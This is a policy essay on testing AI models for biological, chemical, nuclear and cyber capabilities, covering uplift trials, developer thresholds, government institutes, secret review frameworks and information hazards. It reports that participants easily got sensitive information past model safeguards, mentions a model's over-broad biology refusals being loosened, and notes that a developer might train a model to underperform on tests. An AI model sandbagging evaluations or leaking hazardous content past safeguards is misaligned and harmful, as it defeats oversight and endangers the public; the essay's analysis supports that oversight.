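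Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

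Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps across the tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis afterwards because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Participants in both groups considered YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

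These results count against the claim that a 2025 chatbot could turn a novice into a virologist, but they are less reassuring about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the DNA-assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces, but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a workable method, and as many as 41% of them succeeded.

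The models had often given wrong advice at that stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not measure that uplift. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case 41% would overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a related SecureBio article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Their argument draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it is informed opinion and cannot replace another trial.

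In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The pooled estimate makes a fivefold effect unlikely for the 2025 models, but no comparable trial has tested the 2026 models.

### Uplift at the computer

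AI helps much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions from eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. People with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

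The comparison with experts needs care because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had "ample time", in the study's words. Only ten people did most of the written tests, and some participants already had experience of evaluating models. Still, the lower end of the interval is well above no effect. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, which suggests that better users would have scored higher with the models' help.

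Trained biologists might be those better users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial cannot test this, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". This does not prove that the scientists intended harm, but if such people are a threat, a vetting scheme that checks only qualifications would approve some of those it most needs to stop.

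Models' own scores have risen quickly. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of expert virologists. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection reports that its Beam model scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. All 13 models in its comparison also beat the experts on a similar test about human pathogens. The virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the people in the laboratory trial had access to models that did well on it. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further, but it is not evidence that the model can help someone make a weapon.

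### Developers' chemical and biological thresholds

AI companies publish their own judgements of these risks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed its "CB-1" threshold, which means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of "CB-2", the ability to replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 5 between the same thresholds in July. In June, it had said that an earlier Mythos model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

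*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a refusal benchmark, reports that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It also reports that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although Gemini 3 Pro reached the level that triggers an alert.

These claims support the case for vetting, since two leading companies are treating recent models as dangerous enough to need special protection. However, the companies use different thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent policy changes. The judgements also rest partly on caution, as shown by Anthropic's statement that it "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, and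 pointed out that this evidence depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. Outsiders can check such evidence properly only with access to an unrestricted model, so even the case for restriction requires some outside testers.

### The open-weight objection

Restricting tests of closed models may achieve little if anyone can soon download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the gap at less than a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar figure for the gap between American and Chinese models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

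In biology the gap has sometimes been much smaller. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. On practical biology questions relevant to weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. In Reflection's 2026 comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the virology test, the same as Beam and well above o3's leading score from April 2025.

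Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the controls that vetting depends on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists checks on users, filters on questions and answers, and oversight of how people deploy the model. All of these require users to reach the model through the developer. The developer also cannot reverse the release. An unvetted person who wants to run a dangerous-capability evaluation on such a model can already do so. Requiring vetting for the same test on an equally capable closed model would inconvenience honest researchers and hardly affect anyone else.

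The objection is therefore decisive for models that have open-weight equals, but weaker for the newest models, which dangerous-capability evaluations mainly exist to assess. If a closed model were the first to cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, its testers would have material that helps with novel weapons and that no open-weight model could yet provide. A leak could give attackers that material months before an open-weight model could.

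Companies and governments could use those months to prepare. AI Frontiers notes that building safeguards can take a company months, and that restricting access gives governments time to draw up rapid-response plans and stockpile protective equipment. Some of this work has begun. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million in government funding. In the same article, Sella Nevo of RAND says that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. If open-weight models stay nine months behind, defenders will have nine months to study each new capability before it becomes freely available.

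But the value of a delay depends on how people use it, and nobody has measured how much a few months reduce the risk of an attack. Restrictions also burden legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it kept them for virology and toxicology.

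A better basis for deciding when restriction is worthwhile is what the International AI Safety Report calls marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Applied to testing, this standard favours strict vetting for access to a helpful-only model that is well ahead of anything people can download, and to the records of tests on it. The restrictions should loosen as open-weight models catch up. A fixed list of forbidden topics would not adjust in this way, even though a virology question that only one closed model can answer this year may be answerable by a free downloadable model next year.

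## The case for government institutes and classified testing

Supporters of government testing want the state either to run the most sensitive evaluations itself or to decide who may run them, because even a carefully vetted private evaluator lacks some of the information and facilities that a weapons test needs. Intelligence agencies have information about hostile groups and foreign weapons programmes that they will not share with a university. Governments also have staff with security clearances, and rooms and computers built for secret work, where they can keep a helpful-only model and its answers. Finally, a government institute sells no models, while a private assessor may depend on the developer for its next contract.

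Classified information matters because measuring uplift requires knowing what an attacker can already do. An agency that has watched a group fail at one step of building a weapon can check whether a model would get the group past that step, while a private evaluator has to guess where the group is stuck.

### Nuclear weapons

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because American law restricts information about them no matter who produces it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the law could cover a design that a private person worked out from textbooks. It is uncertain how far the government can enforce this against private citizens. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive*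 from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

Suppose an independent researcher gets a chatbot to describe part of a nuclear weapon. To check the description, the researcher would have to ask someone who has seen real designs, but the law bars that person from answering, because confirming a secret detail reveals it. Only someone with a clearance can judge whether the chatbot was right. A developer's safe harbor would not help, since it covers only civil lawsuits.

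The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024 to assess this risk. Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in a Top Secret computing environment, where the agency's staff could question it. Anthropic, the agency and its national laboratories then built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

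This is a good example of secret knowledge improving a public product without becoming public. Anthropic needed to know what a worrying conversation looks like, and the NNSA could explain that without handing over weapon designs. But the secrecy also limits what others can check. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, the NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Even Anthropic could not examine the detailed results, and outsiders cannot tell how close Claude came to giving real help.

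Biology and cybersecurity fit this model less well. No American law classifies a virologist's discovery from the moment it is made, and many of the leading experts work in universities and companies. SecureBio, a private organisation, could judge GPT-5.6 Sol's virology skills with its own specialists. In cybersecurity, governments know of some software flaws and hacking groups that the public does not, but private researchers find many flaws too. Biological and cyber tests may still need secure storage and careful staff, but marking the answers is less likely to require classified information.

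### How CAISI tests models

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover evaluations before a model's release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

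NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can test in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a small institute can use expertise it could not afford to hire. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company was taking part partly because CAISI's technical and national security knowledge complements Microsoft's own testing.

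By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public could not yet use. The number shows that developers cooperate with the center, but not what the tests found or whether any developer changed or delayed a model because of them.

CAISI has since become harder to judge from outside. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The government has also renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

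Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but if the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot find out whether either has.

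### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In late May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order on advanced AI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he did not want the federal government to slow innovation. On June 2 he signed a nearly identical version, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system that works as follows:

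1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.
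4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports, including one from CBS News, usually describe them as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does, so it allows a model to be unavailable to the public for much longer than 30 days.

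The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not require the agencies to measure how much models help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which are central to the argument for classified testing. It also does not name CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, among other officials, but the NSA's director makes the decision on each model. The order therefore moves the most sensitive cyber assessments away from a measurement institute and towards an intelligence agency.

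Officials may not read this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer could release a model without any review and not violate it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless calls the result de facto licensing that is voluntary in name only. The order leaves the government's other powers intact, which supports this argument. In June the United States temporarily restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in effect barring foreign users, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports. A company that has faced such restrictions has a strong reason to accept an invitation from the same government. Whether the review works like a licence depends on how companies respond to this pressure, and outsiders can see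 little of that.

A day after the order, OpenAI proposed a different arrangement, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Federal evaluations of the most capable models would be mandatory, but the government would have no power to decide whether a company may release those models.

### The confidential framework

The agencies finished the framework by early August. The White House did not plan to publish it, and on August 4 it invited technology companies to Washington to go through a draft (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article on the AI Now Institute's site, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would see the details. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of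 a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that goes to court over what it considers abuses of government power, had asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other federal bodies, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It later narrowed its request to the framework, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the system and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

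The government answered on October 30 that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of 30 records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld that document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal discussions. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

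The government claims it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That would be easy to believe about the benchmark's questions, but it is much harder to believe about the legal authority for the system or the point at which a review ends.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute, UK AISI, dates from 2023 and is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before release when developers agree to give it access. It cannot compel them to, whereas the European Commission has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. UK AISI is far better funded than CAISI, and in October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

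UK AISI publishes a good deal about its cyber tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a late version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version. The late version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. The institute has published estimates of how fast models' cyber abilities are growing and has revised them twice. It has also published an investigation of an incident in its own tests, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

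On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest test, called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The institute also disclosed that the simulated network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards. These details matter as much as the score, because they mean the result does not show what the public version could do to a well-defended company.

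When the institute described its approach in February 2024, it also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and publish only a selection of results. Readers therefore have to trust its selection. In December it described its findings as a minimum, and said that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". It probably meant that further testing would find more, but it could also have meant that it had left some results out.

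### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before sharing them with Britain. These accounts are not equally well supported.

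| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee | On the record |
| No organisation outside the United States had the model at its release | Anthropic, in its announcement and as quoted by de Zoete | On the record |
| The White House asked companies to let US agencies test new models first | A senior US official and another person, both unnamed, speaking to Politico | No named official has confirmed it |
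| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph, as relayed by Reuters | No named official has confirmed it |

The first two rows come from ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) and from the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which also describes Politico's sources. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. The government therefore probably had some influence over who received Mythos 5.1, but this statement does not prove that officials told the company to exclude Britain. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

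The unnamed official said that American agencies wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That may be consistent with the official's account, because OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American review, and the agencies may have finished with it first. It is unclear whether the institute missed the models that the two companies launched on September 22. ITPro asked both companies but had received no answer when it published its article.

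A country understandably wants to test a new model first, because if the model can find flaws in power stations and banks, its government can repair its own systems first. But criminals anywhere can use the same model to attack Britain after its release, and British defenders will have had less time to prepare. De Zoete's institute replied to the reports that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it still worked closely with the US government. It also has skills that the Americans may lack, since its budget is much larger. A rule that keeps a model from the better-funded tester makes it more likely that no one will notice a danger.

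The dispute may already be over. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, allowing American developers to give Britain early access again. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it still has access to advanced OpenAI models without safeguards, but not when that access began. Even if the reversal holds, the episode showed that a government institute that relies on voluntary access to foreign companies' models can lose it because of a decision by those companies' own government.

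### Objections to secret testing

On September 9, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), has 28 signatories with very different politics, including the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The signatories accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but argue that it has a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

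The signatories point out that sharing a framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller developers, who cannot prepare for rules they have not seen. It also leaves Congress to write AI legislation without knowing how the existing system works. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

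Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a different argument in a piece that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted as *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He believes government evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If the criteria, evaluators and reasoning are secret, the public has to take the government's word as well as the company's. The results might reflect the company's political connections or a grudge against it.

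The strongest reply disputes that purpose. An opinion column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* concedes that secret approval of medicines or cars would not inspire confidence, but argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the real use of the review is to give the government early warning. Advance knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could help with both attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private.

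This is a reasonable defence of an intelligence programme, but it undermines one of the main arguments for government testing. A state that wants to use a model's abilities has a stake in the results, even if it has no model to sell. An agency that finds a powerful new method of attack may prefer to keep it rather than have the developer remove it. The reply also means that a developer should not present a government review as evidence that its model is safe, since the review was not designed to establish that.

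Some critics object to what the institutes leave out. When the British government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The signatories of the September letter include the National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination, and an association of voice actors, whose work AI can imitate.

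The British government's answer amounts to a division of labour, which has some merit. Specialists with security clearance are scarce, and outsiders can test for discrimination without them, as the study of ChatGPT Health did with a publicly available product. But testers who study discrimination may also want access to models before release or to internal data, and a government that negotiates only about weapons and hacking will not get it for them. Harm to workers is harder still to find by testing a model, because it depends on how employers use the model. Both subjects need their own public testers and funding, and keeping the nuclear tests secret does not justify leaving these subjects out.

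### What a government body could publish

Most of the information that critics want would not help an attacker. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit organisation, proposed five questions that a public account of the American review should answer. The text of the June order answers them only in part:

| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Advanced cyber capabilities above a threshold, which the agencies set through a classified process |
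| How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no rule for what follows |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | The developer and the government choose together; no specific criteria |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | No appeal procedure, and no new rights that a court could enforce |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to tell the public anything |

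The government could answer all five without revealing any test questions. It could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a defended corporate network without human help, while keeping the network itself secret. Londoño likewise sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. A developer that knows the criteria might train its model to do badly on purpose, but keeping the tasks secret protects against that better than hiding the criteria. The companies taking part have seen the framework anyway, so withholding it from everyone else doesn't stop them from gaming the test.

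After each review, the institute could publish the model's name, the dates of testing, the kind of access it had and whether the safeguards were on. It could also report broad results and whether the developer fixed the problems the institute found. UK AISI already publishes much of this for cyber tests, which is good evidence that an institute can do so and still receive models from developers. CAISI could start with its 40 or more completed evaluations, many of which must concern models since released or retired.

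Working attack methods, unrepaired software flaws, hazardous answers, and intelligence about particular groups should stay secret. Occasionally the result itself is dangerous, because attackers could learn from it which model is unusually good at a step in making a weapon. The institute could then delay the announcement until the developer has strengthened its safeguards, or report only that the model needed further protection. For tests of nuclear capabilities, it may never be able to report more than that.

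In August 2026 senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its standards for restricting AI models, with a classified annex if necessary (Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). An institute could report on its tests in the same way, with a public account and a classified annex for legislators and independent reviewers who hold clearances. The reviewers could check that the public account was fair and that officials had not put material in the annex merely because it was embarrassing.

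## Do outside tests of biological and chemical capability spread dangerous information?

The case for limiting dangerous-capability tests assumes that testing can itself spread dangerous knowledge. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named this danger an "information hazard" and defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He did not try to estimate how common or serious such harms are, so his paper supplies terms for the dispute but no evidence about AI testing.

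Three of his terms apply to tests of AI models. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea whose details a capable person can work out alone, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent idea, even one that is already published. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from, and experts who announce which ones worry them most can spare them a long search.

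In these terms, a test of biological or chemical capability can release four things:

| What gets out | Type of hazard | Can anyone limit the damage afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content, such as working laboratory advice | Data hazard | Hardly, because a copied answer stays useful |
| A way past a model's safeguards | Data hazard | Often, because the developer can block the method |
| A description of which threat to pursue | Idea and attention hazard | Hardly, because readers cannot unlearn it |
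| The news that a model is good at something dangerous | Attention hazard | Partly, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards |

The two more hopeful answers apply only to closed models, since developers cannot recall open-weight ones.

### Harm from openness and from secrecy

Some of the evidence for attention hazards comes from the history of biological weapons. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the West's public renunciation of such weapons in the Geneva protocols suggested to Japan that they were useful, and that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. The paper mentions both cases only briefly and relies on other writers. In both, the attackers learned from public alarm, not from a technical report. A developer's announcement that its model has crossed a weapons threshold may therefore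 be a greater attention hazard than a table of scores.

News coverage can also spread dangerous information. Virologists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially ordered DNA. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, notes that specialists already knew this kind of work was possible, but journalists then spelled out its implications for everyone else. He asks authors to be wary even of citing hazardous work that is already public, because many nearly harmless citations together make it easy to find. He left the citations out of one paragraph of his own paper for this reason. Without citations, readers cannot check what such a paragraph claims.

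Advocates of open testing reply that attackers can find the same information themselves. Lewis and colleagues think that depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they probably already know a fact that is easy to discover, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may be unable to discover it alone. The worry about chatbots is mainly about unskilled attackers, which weakens the advocates' reply for biology.

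But secrecy can also do damage. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. Because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it, they withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results indicated that the toxin was less unusual than claimed and that existing antitoxins did work against it. Withholding the sequence had made the mistake harder to find. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

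### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation produces several kinds of material, and they carry different hazards:

| Material | What it contains | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might attack, by what means, and where a model could help | Which threat to pursue |
| Questions | Problems that a weapon-maker might have to solve | Which threat to pursue, if the questions are specific |
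| Answer key | Answers that experts have checked | Dangerous content |
| Model outputs | Everything the model wrote, right or wrong | Dangerous content, and a way past safeguards if the prompts are included |
| Scores | How well each model answered and how often it refused | News that a model is good at something dangerous |

The answer key is usually the most dangerous part of a test because experts have removed its errors. A model's raw outputs are less reliable, and they misled some novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. But once specialists have marked the outputs, a reader can tell which advice to trust, so testers should guard marked transcripts as closely as an answer key.

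A good set of test questions, even without the answers, may show where specialists expect an attacker to get stuck. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to discover. A threat model that identifies this piece helps an attacker even without supplying it. A vaguer description, such as "troubleshooting problems in virology", reveals very little.

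Scores contain no technical content, but they can help an attacker choose a model. A model's knowledge is less useful to an attacker if the model refuses dangerous requests, so knowing that a model has a low refusal rate may help them more than knowing that it has a high knowledge score. SecureBio nevertheless published GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, which was well below that of the best models. Customers and governments can also learn from that rate that the developer needs to improve the model's refusals.

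In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight model on 1,010 questions and withheld its name because it refused so few of them. This avoids directing attackers to the model, but it also prevents companies that may be building products on it from learning that the finding applies to them. The protection is probably modest, since an attacker could try several leading open-weight models in turn.

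### Published and withheld benchmarks

Test designers withhold questions both to keep dangerous information from attackers and to prevent contamination, two reasons that are easy to confuse. Contamination happens when published questions end up in a model's training data and the model reproduces answers it could not have worked out. This makes the test a poor measure of the model's ability but does not help an attacker.

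Anyone can judge a published benchmark and compare models on it, but the benchmarks that are safe to publish may reveal less about how dangerous a model is. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined three benchmarks that developers often use. They found that many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a large multiple-choice test, resembled those in a science quiz. Another benchmark tests whether a model can find errors inserted into public laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct protocol. They considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it covers practical problems whose solutions are hard to find online. For the same reason, an answer key to such a test would be more useful to an attacker.

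Even on a good benchmark, a low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because a model that fails an easy test probably adds little risk.

Designers can publish part of a benchmark. Ackerman and colleagues publish their questions without standard answers, which lowers the hazard but means specialists have to mark each response. A developer can also keep the whole set private except for one example with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in its 2024 report on biological threats. One example is unlikely to contaminate a benchmark, and readers can see from it whether the test asks for facts, plans or detailed instructions.

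### Toxic molecules and DNA orders

A well-known 2022 study produced results that were themselves hazardous. Researchers reported that they had redirected a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules and withheld operational details when they published. The review concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules were toxic.

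The researchers could withhold the data, but their finding was the idea itself, so they could not warn other chemists about the danger without also telling a malicious chemist that the approach was possible. Whether the warning was worth it depends on how many developers then protected their models and how many attackers had not already thought of the approach, but the review gives neither number.

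The second study concerned companies that make DNA to order. They use software to screen each order for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, researchers used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern, and the screening tools could not reliably detect the new versions. The researchers then developed and deployed patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

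Microsoft's *researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work, with all experiments done by computer simulation. During that time, the team distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world, before the paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, people disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. Microsoft settled on tiered access to the data and methods, which it runs with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation.

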